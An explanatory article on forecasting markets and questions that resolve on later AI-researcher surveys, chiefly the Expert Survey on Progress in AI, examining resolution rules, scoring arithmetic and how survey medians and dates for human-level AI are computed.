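# Forecasting questions about AI that resolve on a later survey, community forecast or official statement

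## How a forecasting question can resolve on later opinion

A forecasting question is a question about the future that people answer with probabilities and someone later settles against evidence. Most concern events, such as an election or a rocket launch. Some questions about artificial intelligence (AI) instead settle on what experts, forecasters or an institution later say about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) or the risk of an AI catastrophe. In *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a market that a user opened on the play-money betting site Manifold, traders bet on whether the median respondent in the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a repeated survey of AI researchers, will put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome above 5%.

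The market resolves on researchers' survey answers, so a median of 6% would settle it YES even if no harm ever came. Someone who thinks extinction nearly certain could sensibly bet NO if they believe researchers are complacent. The survey item asks respondents to assume that machines able to outdo people at every task will exist at some point, then to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. Respondents therefore don't estimate whether or when such machines will exist.

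The answer to a question that resolves on later opinion is what some group or body will say, not the event they speak about. The forecasting site Metaculus makes a related distinction in its rules. Some questions are about the acts or statements of a particular organisation, such as the Electoral College's count in a US presidential election. Others are about the facts themselves but are resolved using an organisation's figure as a good enough estimate, such as the US public health agency's count of COVID-19 deaths. An error by the agency would make the answer about deaths wrong, but the answer to the 5% market would be right even if the surveyed researchers were mistaken, because it depends only on their opinion.

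### Why ask about opinion at all

If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to collect a payout for predicting it. *AI Timeline Prediction Markets*, a page by AI Impacts, the research group that runs ESPAI, says that markets in general cannot reward a correct prediction when the predicted outcome prevents the payout. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* classes markets that can never resolve as unranked and gives "Will all humans die by AI" as its example.

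The damage goes beyond a missing prize, as the arithmetic of scoring makes plain. Metaculus builds its scores on the logarithmic rule, under which a forecaster receives ln p, where p is the probability they gave to the outcome that happened. Somebody who believes an event has probability q, and who reports p, expects a score of

q · ln p + (1 − q) · ln(1 − p).

A forecaster who believes an event has probability q and enters p has an expected log score of q · ln(p) + (1 − q) · ln(1 − p). This is largest when p equals q, so reporting honestly gives the best expected score. If the event is extinction, nobody will be alive to award the first term, and the remaining term, (1 − q) · ln(1 − p), is largest at p = 0. A forecaster who cares only about the score should then enter the lowest figure the site accepts, which is 0.1% on Metaculus, whatever they believe. Many people will report honestly anyway,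 but the score no longer gives them a reason to. A question about a survey median avoids this problem because people will be alive to receive their scores whatever the median turns out to be.

Questions about when AGI will arrive are difficult for a different reason. Its arrival need not stop anyone from paying out, but it may take a long time, and people may disagree about whether it has happened. The markets and aggregators that AI Impacts listed in January 2024 gave dates between 2031 and 2038 for human-level AI, so a forecaster who trusted them faced a wait of seven years or more for a score. A question about a survey's result can resolve much sooner and with less dispute. In its advice to question writers, Metaculus similarly rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as ambiguous and recommends a question on the country's score in the 2050 edition of *Freedom in the World*, a published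 rating.

A question about opinion can still be slow or unclear to resolve. Manifold's *What will be the median p(doom) of AI researchers after AGI* is about the probability that researchers will give to extinction or a similarly bad outcome once AGI exists. It closes in 2101, and somebody must decide that AGI has arrived before the question can resolve.

### Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus users submit forecasts rather than betting against each other. They enter a probability, or a probability distribution for a date or quantity, and can revise it until the question closes. The site publishes a community prediction, which is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. On a yes-or-no question, a community prediction of 30% means that about half the weighted forecasts are above 30% and half are below. On a question about a date, the median is the date with half of the combined distribution's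 probability before it and half after. Both differ from the median in the 5% market, which comes from survey respondents who may never have visited a forecasting site.

Metaculus users compete mostly for reputation, though its tournaments pay cash. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two main scores, which replaced an older points system in late 2023. The Baseline score gives 0 for a forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question and 100 for a perfect forecast. A forecast of 80% earns +68 if the answer is Yes and −132 if it is No. Someone who believes the probability is 80% can therefore expect +28 on average by forecasting 80%, but only +21 by exaggerating to 90%. The Peer score compares each forecaster with everyone else on the question and sums to zero across them. Both scores are averaged over the question's whole lifetime, so a good forecast entered early earns more than the same forecast entered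 on the last day. Forecasters receive both scores only after the question resolves.

Manifold is a market where people trade with mana, a play currency that they cannot convert to cash. Each new user starts with 1,000 mana. A share in the correct outcome pays one mana, so Manifold explains a price of 75% as meaning that traders will spend up to 75 mana for a return of 100 if they are right. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can buy, which pushes the price up. The price therefore depends on how much people stake as well as on how many hold a view. When there is little mana to trade against, one large bet can move the price a long way, which makes it much easier for one person to shift than Metaculus's median.

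The sites also differ in who decides the answer, which matters a good deal for questions about opinion. On Metaculus only administrators can resolve a question, and they treat the written terms as something like a legal contract. On Manifold the person who created the market resolves it and may use their own judgement. Manifold's launch post defended this choice on the grounds that strict objective criteria confine people to narrow questions, chosen because they are easier to settle. A trader in the 5% market therefore has to forecast how the creator will read the rule as well as how the researchers will answer. Moderators can overturn a resolution in exceptional cases. If a creator has disappeared, Manifold's instructions let three moderators settle the market if they all agree that the evidence favours one reading.

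### What the written rule has to fix

Resolution criteria are the written rules for what evidence settles a question, who applies the rules and when. For a question about later opinion, they need to specify which survey, forecast or statement counts (the resolution source), the statistic to take from it, a threshold, a deadline and a fallback in case the source fails.

The 5% market resolves on the "next" ESPAI. That word is clear enough while surveys are rare. Once there are several waves, some of them finished but unpublished, traders need to know whether "next" goes by interview date or publication date. The market on opinion after AGI is even less specific. Its description cites the 2022 survey as background but doesn't name a survey that would settle it.

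Choosing a statistic is hard because one survey produces many numbers. The median and mean of the same answers can fall on opposite sides of a threshold. The wording of the survey question also matters. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) contains an item on "extremely bad" outcomes and three differently phrased questions on human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. One of the three refers to AI advances in general, another to human inability to control advanced AI, and the third to the next 100 years. A rule that mentions only "the survey's probability of extinction" would leave the resolver to choose among them.

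Dates require more processing. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averages the curves, and takes the year when the average crosses 50%, which is not the date the middle respondent gave. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. The answer to a question about "the survey's date for human-level AI" therefore depends partly on the analysts' choices, so a careful question writer specifies the published aggregate.

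The creator of the 5% market set its threshold at the median from the 2022 survey, and the market resolves YES only if the new median is above 5%. An unchanged median is a realistic possibility because respondents answer in round numbers. It would resolve the market NO, but would have resolved it YES if the wording were "at least 5%".

Deadlines on both sites are not always firm. Manifold advises creators to extend the closing date if a market closes before it can be resolved, and Metaculus says its listed resolution dates are often only approximate. This matters to traders because a question that depends on a survey may stay unresolved until the survey comes out, even if that is after the listed date.

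By default, Metaculus administrators will try to replace a defunct or inadequate source with a functional equivalent. This works well for a count of deaths but badly for opinion, because a different survey, with different people and different wording, measures something else. Question writers can prevent the substitution by stating that the question tracks one source regardless of others. If a question can't be answered, Metaculus resolves it as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear or unavailable, and annuls it when the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions failed. Manifold's counterpart is the N/A resolution, which cancels the market, returns the mana traders staked and takes back any profit from shares they sold earlier. Only moderators and staff can use it, and Manifold tells creators not to count on it. The description of the 5% market contains no instructions for what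 to do if the survey never appears.

### Whose opinion settles the question

A question may resolve on an expert survey, a later community forecast or a statement from a named body. The people who answer a survey are mostly not the people who forecast its results, but the two groups can overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel whose members have also predicted how the panel will answer in 2030. Such a forecast of other people's answers is called a metaprediction.

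A question can also resolve on a later community forecast, such as the figure that Metaculus's community prediction on another question will show on a given day. The same users can forecast that figure and help to produce it. Questions that resolve on a statement from a named body are more familiar. Metaculus once asked when the World Health Organization would next declare an international public health emergency, and resolved the question as July 23, 2022, the day of the declaration. For AI, the body might be a company that rates the dangers of its own models. A small group then decides the answer by its own procedure, and sometimes has a stake in the result.

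ESPAI is the most important survey for the markets on AI researchers. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* she said the 2024 results were coming soon. The team writes to researchers who recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people took part. In 2023 the team added four venues and reached 18,459 working email addresses; 2,778 people responded, or 15%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with a particular interest in risk, and respondents received $50. The questions are almost identical in each wave, so a change in the answers is unlikely to come from a change in wording, which makes the survey attractive to people writing forecasting questions. But most respondents see only a random selection of the questions, so far fewer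 people may answer a given question than take the survey.

Two of the survey's terms recur in the markets. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, working without human help, can do every task to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people can. Full automation of labor is reached when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both concern what is feasible, not what employers adopt, and both exclude work where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. Only the HLMI question assumes that science continues without major disruption. Respondents date full automation much later than HLMI, so question writers cannot treat the two as interchangeable. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, find this gap surprising, given how close the definitions are, and do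 not know what explains it.

### From what a body says to what is true

Readers usually care about the event more than the opinion, and elementary probability gives the link between them. Let X be the claim, for instance that AGI has arrived, and let S be the event that the chosen body says X. Then

P(S) = P(S | X) · P(X) + P(S | not X) · P(not X).

In words, the chance that the body says X is the chance that it says so if X is true, times the chance of X, plus the chance that it says so if X is false, times the chance that X is false. A market on S gives an estimate of the left-hand side only. Collecting the terms in P(X) gives

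P(S) = P(S | not X) + [P(S | X) − P(S | not X)] · P(X).

The bracket, P(S | X) − P(S | not X), measures how well the body's statements track the truth. It equals 1 if the body says X exactly when X is true, and the market's price is then also a price on X. If the body would say the same thing either way, the bracket equals 0 and the price carries no information about X. In between, recovering P(X) means subtracting P(S | not X) from the price and dividing by the bracket, and both numbers have to come from outside the market.

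The size of the bracket depends on what the body can observe. People deciding whether AGI has arrived can examine existing systems, although a loose definition or a commercial interest may still sway them. Researchers estimating the risk of extinction cannot observe the outcome. Their answers can depend on whether the world is heading for disaster only to the extent that this already affects the evidence available at the time of the survey. The 5% market is tied even less directly to extinction, because S there is a median above 5%, and a researcher who gives extinction a 6% chance has not said that it will happen. Grace and colleagues also caution that the respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". The bracket for this market is probably small, and a rise in the market's price is better evidence about researchers' opinions than about the danger.

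## Markets on how AI researchers will next rate the risk of extinction

The 5% market depends on a single survey item, which its description quotes in full. The item offers five outcomes, which are "extremely good", on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and "extremely bad". Only the median for "extremely bad" counts, and the market would resolve NO if that median were exactly 5%, as it was in 2022.

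### Which survey was "next"

The Manifold user DismalScientist opened the market in 2024. In the description, DismalScientist mentioned surveys in 2016 and 2022 and guessed that the next might come in 2028. But AI Impacts had already run another in October 2023, and Grace and colleagues posted the results in the first week of January 2024. The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not published their answers as of March 2026. The market had to resolve NO if "next" meant the 2023 survey, but the answer wasn't public if it meant the 2024 one.

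The market was due to close on 1 April 2026. Six days before that, a bot called Terminator2 asked whether the 2023 survey would count. DismalScientist answered that the market would resolve on the 2024 results, because it was created in 2024, and moved the closing date into 2027 to wait for them.

Both readings are defensible. The description starts from the 2022 survey, and the next one was in 2023, but someone who read "next" when the market opened would expect a survey that hadn't happened yet. DismalScientist's choice also kept the question open, whereas under the other reading people would have spent two years betting on a number that anyone could look up.

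The ruling should have raised the price, and simple algebra shows by how much. Suppose traders give a chance a to the 2023 reading and a chance r to a median above 5% in the 2024 survey. The 2023 reading guarantees NO, so a fair price before the ruling is

(1 − a) · r.

The ruling sets a to zero, so the fair price becomes r. A bot put the price at 60% about a week before the original closing date, and by May it was 69%. If the ruling alone explains the rise, then 1 − a was 60/69 before the ruling, so traders had given the 2023 reading a probability of about 13%. This estimate is rough because the market was very thin. By May, 49 accounts had traded about 3,300 mana in all, little more than three new users receive for signing up.

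### How the bots reasoned

One bot had earlier bought NO at 80%, and the price on Manifold was down to 64% by early March 2026. More NO orders followed at 56% and 60% before the ruling. Accounts that Manifold marks as bots wrote nearly all the reasoning in the comments, and all of it favoured NO. The traders who kept the price above 50% didn't give their reasons in the comments.

The bot that bought at 80% treated the 2023 survey as one that might count, and called 5% "a stubborn Schelling point". A Schelling point is an answer people choose without consulting each other because it stands out. The term fits loosely here, since survey respondents gain nothing by matching one another. The bot was describing a rounding habit, in which people who think a risk is small but real write down 5%. Yet it gave a 55% chance that the 2024 median would be above 5%, which is hard to reconcile with a median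 that barely moves.

At a price of 80%, a NO share costs 0.20 mana and pays 1 mana if the market resolves NO. The bot's estimate implied a 45% chance of NO even if the 2024 survey counted, so by that estimate the share was worth at least 0.45 mana. At a price of 56%, the same share costs 0.44 mana, so a trader who agreed with the bot about researchers would expect to gain almost nothing unless the 2023 survey counted. For that trader, buying NO at 56% was mostly a bet on how DismalScientist would read one word, and DismalScientist ruled that the 2023 survey did not count.

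Researchers answered the 2024 survey in 2024, so later events could not affect their answers. Another commenter overlooked this, arguing that YES needed a significant shift in expert opinion, caused by a near-disaster or a dramatic jump in capabilities, and that neither had happened. By March 2026, traders were guessing at a number that had existed for more than a year, and anyone who had seen the data could have traded on it.

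### Four questions about the worst outcomes

After the ruling, a bot asked DismalScientist to confirm that the item in the description would decide the market. It noted that ESPAI also has a question about losing control of AI, whose median it gave as 10% "across all three waves". The request was sensible, because a repeat of that median would mean YES if that question decided the market. The figure is right for only two waves, since the only median AI Impacts lists for 2016 is the one for "extremely bad" outcomes.

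| Survey | People who took it | "Extremely bad" outcome | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | The same, from inability to control AI | The same, from AI advances within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 5% | 10% | not asked |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than the broader event. Yet its median of 10% is twice as high. AI Impacts assigned the three extinction questions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. The question's wording probably raised the estimates, perhaps because it gives people a specific way for things to go wrong.

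The answers to the four questions also differed less than the medians suggest. Few people answer 6%, 7%, 8% or 9%, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest number of answers change. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 51% must be for the loss-of-control question, because its median was 10%, which requires at least half the respondents to answer 10% or more. Although that median was double the others, the share of respondents answering 10% or more differed by at most 13 percentage points between any two questions.

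The broad extinction question and the "extremely bad" question both had a median of 5% in 2023, but their means differed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the extinction question, from 1,321 answers. The bots put the mean for "extremely bad" at 9%. The lower mean may come from the format, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes for the "extremely bad" question but gave a single, separate probability for extinction.

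All four questions cover other terrible outcomes as well as extinction, so none of these figures estimates the risk of extinction alone. Katja Grace of AI Impacts counts this among the survey's main weaknesses. Some respondents wrote in about other dangers, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those than about extinction. The 5% market could resolve YES because researchers had become more worried about, say, a lasting dictatorship, even if their views on extinction hadn't changed.

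Some critics doubt that respondents who write 5% believe the risk is close to 5%. Grace discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group gave extinction probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the researchers listed some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". She replies that somebody who believed in a 0.0001% risk and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that many respondents gave far more than 5%, and it would be strange if they too had meant a tiny number. Her reply is persuasive for respondents who gave 10% or more, but less so for those who use 5% to mean "unlikely". The dispute matters much less to traders than to people who want to use the survey to judge the danger, because ESPAI keeps the same format from year to year and any distortion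 should carry over.

### How far opinion has to move

The bots were right that a median can stay the same while opinion changes. Suppose 100 researchers' answers are ranked from lowest to highest. Forty are below 5%, eighteen are exactly 5% and forty-two are above. The 50th and 51st answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%.

Now suppose some of the people at or below 5% change their answers to 10%. After seven have switched, 49 people are above 5% and the median hasn't moved. An eighth leaves 50 people on each side, and the median, usually taken as the average of the two middle answers, becomes 7.5% if nobody has answered between 5% and 10%. A ninth raises it to 10%. An exact tie is unlikely in a survey of more than a thousand people, so in practice more than 8 in every 100 have to switch to change how the market resolves.

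The 40–18–42 split is invented, but it fits within the limits that the published results put on the real one. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad, and that 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes. The other 52% of the group, or about 35% of all respondents (0.68 × 0.52), must have given less than 5%. At least 38% of all respondents gave 10% or more. That leaves at most 27% who gave at least 5% but less than 10%.

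The 38% figure matters most for the market. If at least 38% of respondents already put the risk above 5% in 2023, at most about another 12% would have to join them to raise the median. That would be a real but not huge change of opinion, and the share needed could be much smaller. AI Impacts has released the anonymised 2023 answers, so a trader could count the people who answered exactly 5% and calculate the precise share. The bots' comments cite the medians and means but not this count.

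Luck in who responds is unlikely to be enough by itself unless opinion was already close to the line. Every ESPAI respondent gets the "extremely bad" item, so roughly 1,500 people should have answered it in 2024. If 42% of all researchers would answer above 5%, the share in a random sample of that size has a standard error of

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 1,500) ≈ 1.3 percentage points.

A sample with more than half of the answers above 5% would then be over six standard errors from the true share, which practically never happens by chance. If the true share were 49%, such a sample could easily occur, because it could be less than one standard error away.

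Changes in who responds haven't shifted the median so far. AI Impacts invited authors from more publication venues in 2023, and the median stayed at 5%. On the questions about extinction or disempowerment, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. Grace considered the case in which the few people who dropped out of the survey were all the least worried. The true median for "extremely bad" would then be the current 47.5th percentile, which is also 5%.

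The bots also used the mean as evidence for NO. By their figures, it fell from about 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. A trader on another Manifold market gives the same 14% for 2022. But a falling mean is weak evidence about whether the median will rise. In the line of 100 researchers, the 42 people above 5% could lower their answers by an average of 12 points each, and the mean would drop by five points without anybody crossing 5%.

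*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a median of 2% for "extremely bad" in a separate 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, so rounding alone doesn't explain ESPAI's result of 5%. Some respondents near the median are evidently willing to write 2% when they think the risk is below 5%, and they might equally write 7% or 10% when they think it is higher.

### Where the market stands

The results that DismalScientist was waiting for had appeared by August 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The creator can now settle the market by looking up the median for "extremely bad" outcomes, which the announcement doesn't give. The rest of the announcement's title describes AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but "unsafe" could fit a median of either 5% or 10%, since AI Impacts presented 5% as a serious level of concern in earlier years.

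The word "sooner" gives a somewhat better argument for YES. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the risk of a deadly AI-related global catastrophe about five times higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists among them agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. If the researchers in the 2024 ESPAI expected advanced AI sooner, they might also have thought it more dangerous. But when expectations last moved, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers brought forward their date for HLMI by 13 years and the median for "extremely bad" outcomes stayed the same.

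A persistence forecast, which assumes that the next reading will equal the last one, would therefore have been NO. It would have been right for both previous waves. Two successes are weak evidence, particularly as six years passed before the first of those waves and only one before the second. Even so, 69% was a high price for YES in May 2026 unless traders knew something about the unpublished answers, because YES required a shift that the survey had not shown since 2016.

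A companion market covers the probability that researchers give to "extremely good" outcomes. The medians for both extremes could rise in the same survey. Each respondent's five figures have to add to 100%, but people can raise both extremes by taking probability from the three outcomes in between. AI Impacts found that high hopes and serious fears usually went together in 2023, with few people confident either way. A trader who used one market to hedge the other could therefore lose on both.

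### The average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025

Leo Gao, an AI safety researcher, wrote the Manifold market *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?*, which was to resolve to the mean of all the year's surveys, weighted by sample size. Each survey had to ask specifically about extinction caused by AI. Traders would decide, by discussion or a vote in the comments, which surveys had major methodological problems and so wouldn't count.

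Gao's market could resolve to a percentage instead of YES or NO. If the average came out at 16%, each YES share would pay 0.16 mana. The price of 20% in April 2025 was therefore an estimate of the average, not the probability of an event. A trader whose estimate was off by one percentage point would gain or lose only about 0.01 mana per share, whereas in the 5% market a tiny difference in the median can decide between YES and NO.

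The market's description gave the current number as "around 5-10%" and linked to the 2022 ESPAI results. A commenter asked whether Gao meant the mean or the median. In the linked survey, the mean probability of "extremely bad" outcomes was 14% and the median was 5%, while the 5–10% came from the medians for extinction. If the market resolved on the mean, anyone who started from the description's figure would have been far too low.

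Even the phrase "mean of all surveys" leaves open which number to take from each survey. Suppose one survey of 1,500 people has a mean of 16% and a median of 5%, and another of 300 people has a mean of 30% and a median of 20%. Weighted by sample size, the means average 18.3% and the medians average 7.5%. Using the means is the natural reading of "average", and the April price of 20% suggests that most traders read it that way.

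Finding a survey that qualified was harder. Researchers answered the 2024 ESPAI in 2024 and AI Impacts published it in 2026, so neither date fell in 2025. It also would not have qualified on a strict reading of the criteria, because none of its questions is about extinction alone. That reading would also exclude the 2022 survey, which Gao had used as the baseline.

A much larger survey came out in 2025, but it didn't ask for the probability of extinction. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" In their RAI UK article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concludes from the replies that extinction isn't researchers' main worry. Grace criticises the survey's 4% response rate, which was well below ESPAI's. The findings don't contradict those of ESPAI, in which AI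 Impacts asked for probabilities, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as the biggest worry.

If there were no surveys in 2025, Gao's market would resolve N/A. To avoid this, Gao offered, without promising, to question random people at a machine learning conference. The offer made a resolution more likely but gave Gao considerable influence over it. A poll of 100 people would hardly matter beside a survey of 1,500, but if it were the only one, the result would depend on which conference Gao chose and who agreed to take part.

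A survey's result can depend far more on who answers than on any change of opinion from one year to the next. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at an event on AI risk at Harvard University, using an adapted version of ESPAI's broad extinction question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median was in the 40–60% range. Two years earlier, AI researchers had given a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and also to differences in wording and answer format and to changes in AI itself. Forecasters with an interest in AI also give high estimates. About three-quarters of those who took the AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2025 gave more than 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes, according to the research group Epoch AI. A few dozen people like these would raise the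 result of a small conference poll, so traders would have had to guess how many would answer as well as what researchers in general believed.

### The survey reported in November 2026

In late 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. That result can't settle any of these markets because it doesn't give a probability of extinction. People can favour a slowdown because of job losses or misuse while thinking extinction very unlikely. Gao's market accepts only surveys from 2025. The 5% market and its companion rely on ESPAI, and DismalScientist has tied the 5% market to the 2024 wave, so even a new survey that asked the right question would come too late to count.

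## Markets on the next survey's dates for human-level AI, and on whether it will appear

A much smaller market, Manifold's *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, also resolves on the 2024 survey. Traders bet on whether researchers' combined answers will put the 50% date for full automation of labor, the year by which it is as likely as not to have happened, after 2080. In December 2025 the price was 69%. Only four people had traded, for about 54 mana in all, so one newcomer with the usual 1,000 mana could have moved the price a long way in either direction.

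The creator counted the 2023 survey among the past ones and expected another in 2024, so "next" is much clearer here than in the 5% market. The description lists full automation dates of 2138, 2164 and 2116 for the three past surveys, all well after 2080. It also lists HLMI dates of 2061, 2060 and 2048, with the remark that HLMI "arguably means roughly the same thing". The 2048 date should be 2047, the figure Grace and colleagues published.

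A one-year slip could decide a market whose threshold is close to the last result, though it can't affect one about 2080. AI Impacts has also published two HLMI dates for the 2022 survey. Its first report, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), gave 2059, and the later paper gave 2060. A market on whether the 2022 survey would put HLMI before 2060 could have resolved YES on the first report and NO on the paper.

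### How well each survey predicted the next

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Change | 50% date for full automation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | | 2138 | |
| 2022 | 2060 | 1 year sooner | 2164 | 26 years later |
| 2023 | 2047 | 13 years sooner | 2116 | 48 years sooner |

A persistence forecast for HLMI would have missed by one year in 2022 and 13 years in 2023, an average of 7 years. For full automation, it would have missed by 26 years in 2022 and 48 years in 2023, an average of 37 years.

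A persistence forecast did worse when the two surveys were closer together, even though opinion had less time to change. The HLMI date moved by one year in the six years after 2016, then by 13 years in little more than one. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that short interval, which is a likely reason for the shift. Some of it may also have come from a change in who answered, since AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues in 2023 instead of two. The mix of respondents can matter because, according to AI Impacts, people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI sooner than other respondents did in 2023.

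The calendar dates show only part of the change between 2016 and 2022. ESPAI asks how many years away a milestone is, or how likely it is within a given number of years. The combined HLMI date was 45 years away in 2016 and 38 years away in 2022. If the wait had stayed at 45 years, the 2022 date would have been 2067. A forecaster could assume that the wait, rather than the date, will stay the same. For HLMI, this would have missed the 2022 date by 7 years and the following survey's date by 14, worse than assuming the same date. For full automation, it would have missed by 20 and 49 years, slightly better on average than assuming the same date.

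Both baselines would resolve the market YES for the 2024 survey. Keeping the same date gives 2116 for full automation, and keeping the same wait gives 2117. The market resolves NO only if the date moves at least 36 years earlier. It had moved that far in one of the two previous updates, so the persistence forecast favours YES, but YES is not a safe bet.

Some rough arithmetic turns this into a price. Suppose that changes between surveys follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a typical size taken from the two past changes:

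√((26² + 48²) / 2) ≈ 39 years.

The chance that the date stays after 2080 is then about 82%. If the curve is centred instead on the average past change, which moved the date 11 years earlier, the same two changes imply a standard deviation of about 52 years, and the chance falls to 68%. Two changes are too few to choose between these models, but 69% was a reasonable price for YES, even though so few people had set it.

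The word "sooner" in the title of AI Impacts' announcement of the 2024 results is some evidence for NO, but the announcement gives no year. A full automation date of 2090 would be 26 years sooner than the previous survey's and would still resolve the market YES. "Sooner" might also refer mainly to HLMI. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date became slightly earlier while the full automation date became about 25 years later, so one can't safely be inferred from the other.

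### How the calculation moves the date

AI Impacts finds its 50% dates by averaging gamma curves based on answers to two kinds of question. Half of the respondents give the number of years until full automation is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half give the probability of full automation within 10, 20 and 50 years.

Respondents who named years gave quite different forecasts from those who gave probabilities. In the 2023 answers that Adamczewski reanalysed, the median respondent who named years put a 50% chance of full automation 70 years away, in 2093, while the median respondent who gave probabilities saw only a 10% chance of it by 2073. For HLMI, the median respondent who named years gave 20 years for a 50% chance, while the median probability given for the next 40 years was 50%, so the question format alone roughly doubled the wait. The published date combines both formats, and a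 resolver who used only one would get a different answer.

AI Impacts averages respondents' probabilities for each year, rather than the number of years they give, because a few enormous answers would distort the mean. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years. The main alternative is to take the median probability for each year. The choice matters most when researchers fall into two camps, as Adamczewski found they do on full automation. For 2080 and 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another near 100%.

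Suppose 52 of 100 researchers give a 90% chance of full automation by 2100 and the other 48 give 2%. The average is

0.52 × 90% + 0.48 × 2% ≈ 48%,

so the averaged curve has not reached 50% and the survey's date is after 2100. The median probability is 90%, so the median curve has already passed 50% and its date is before 2100. If just three people move from the first camp to the second, the average drops to 45% but the median drops to 2%, and both dates are then after 2100. The median can thus respond violently to a few people when opinion is this divided.

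Adamczewski prefers the median but has "very low" confidence that it improves on the average. He also pools the answers to the HLMI and full automation questions, which he regards as two wordings of the same question, and weights them equally. Third, he replaces the gamma curves, which have only two adjustable parameters and so often cannot pass through all three of a person's answers. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve implied 99.98%. But correcting such errors makes little difference to the combined result.

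| What Adamczewski calculated from the 2023 answers | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, with gamma curves and average probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, with gamma curves and average probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, with flexible curves and median probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Even with the earlier settings, Adamczewski's 50% date for full automation is six years sooner than the published 2116. His pooled date of 2073, which is before 2080, would turn a YES into a NO. A careful resolver wouldn't use it, because it isn't a date for full automation alone, but the market's description doesn't specify a calculation. AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for later surveys, and he recommends a single headline estimate that covers both questions. If the 2024 report follows his advice, the resolver may have to look further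 for the separate date or work it out from the answers. In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Weinstein-Raun (2024) invited anyone to run their own analysis with the public code, so traders who disagreed about the method could each produce a date to support their side.

The date for full automation may jump about so much because the averaged curve is so flat. In the table, it rises from 20% in 2051 to 50% in 2110, or about half a percentage point a year, and then takes another 733 years to reach 80%. A small change in the probabilities therefore moves the 50% date by many years. The HLMI curve climbs nearly four times as fast between its 20% and 50% dates, so the same change in opinion moves its 50% date less. If the rise between 2051 and 2110 was roughly steady, researchers in 2023 gave full automation an average chance of about 35% by 2080. That average would have to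 rise by 15 percentage points for the market to resolve NO.

A question about the change between two surveys might depend less on how answers are combined than one with a fixed threshold. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, reports a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance of full automation, which would be 2116. The averaged curves gave 2138. By 2023 the median answer gave 2093 and the averaged curves 2116. The two measures were more than 20 years apart in both surveys, but they moved earlier by almost the same amount, 23 and 22 years. A question creator who asked whether the date would come forward by ten years, and required the same calculation for both surveys, would have avoided much of the dispute over the date itself.

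Traders who rely on other people's summaries may miss the full automation date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, likewise reports 2047 as the survey's result and uses full automation as an example of how wording affects answers. A trader who knew only that researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 would think a date after 2080 very unlikely and buy NO, even though the published date for full automation is 2116.

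### Whether the survey would appear

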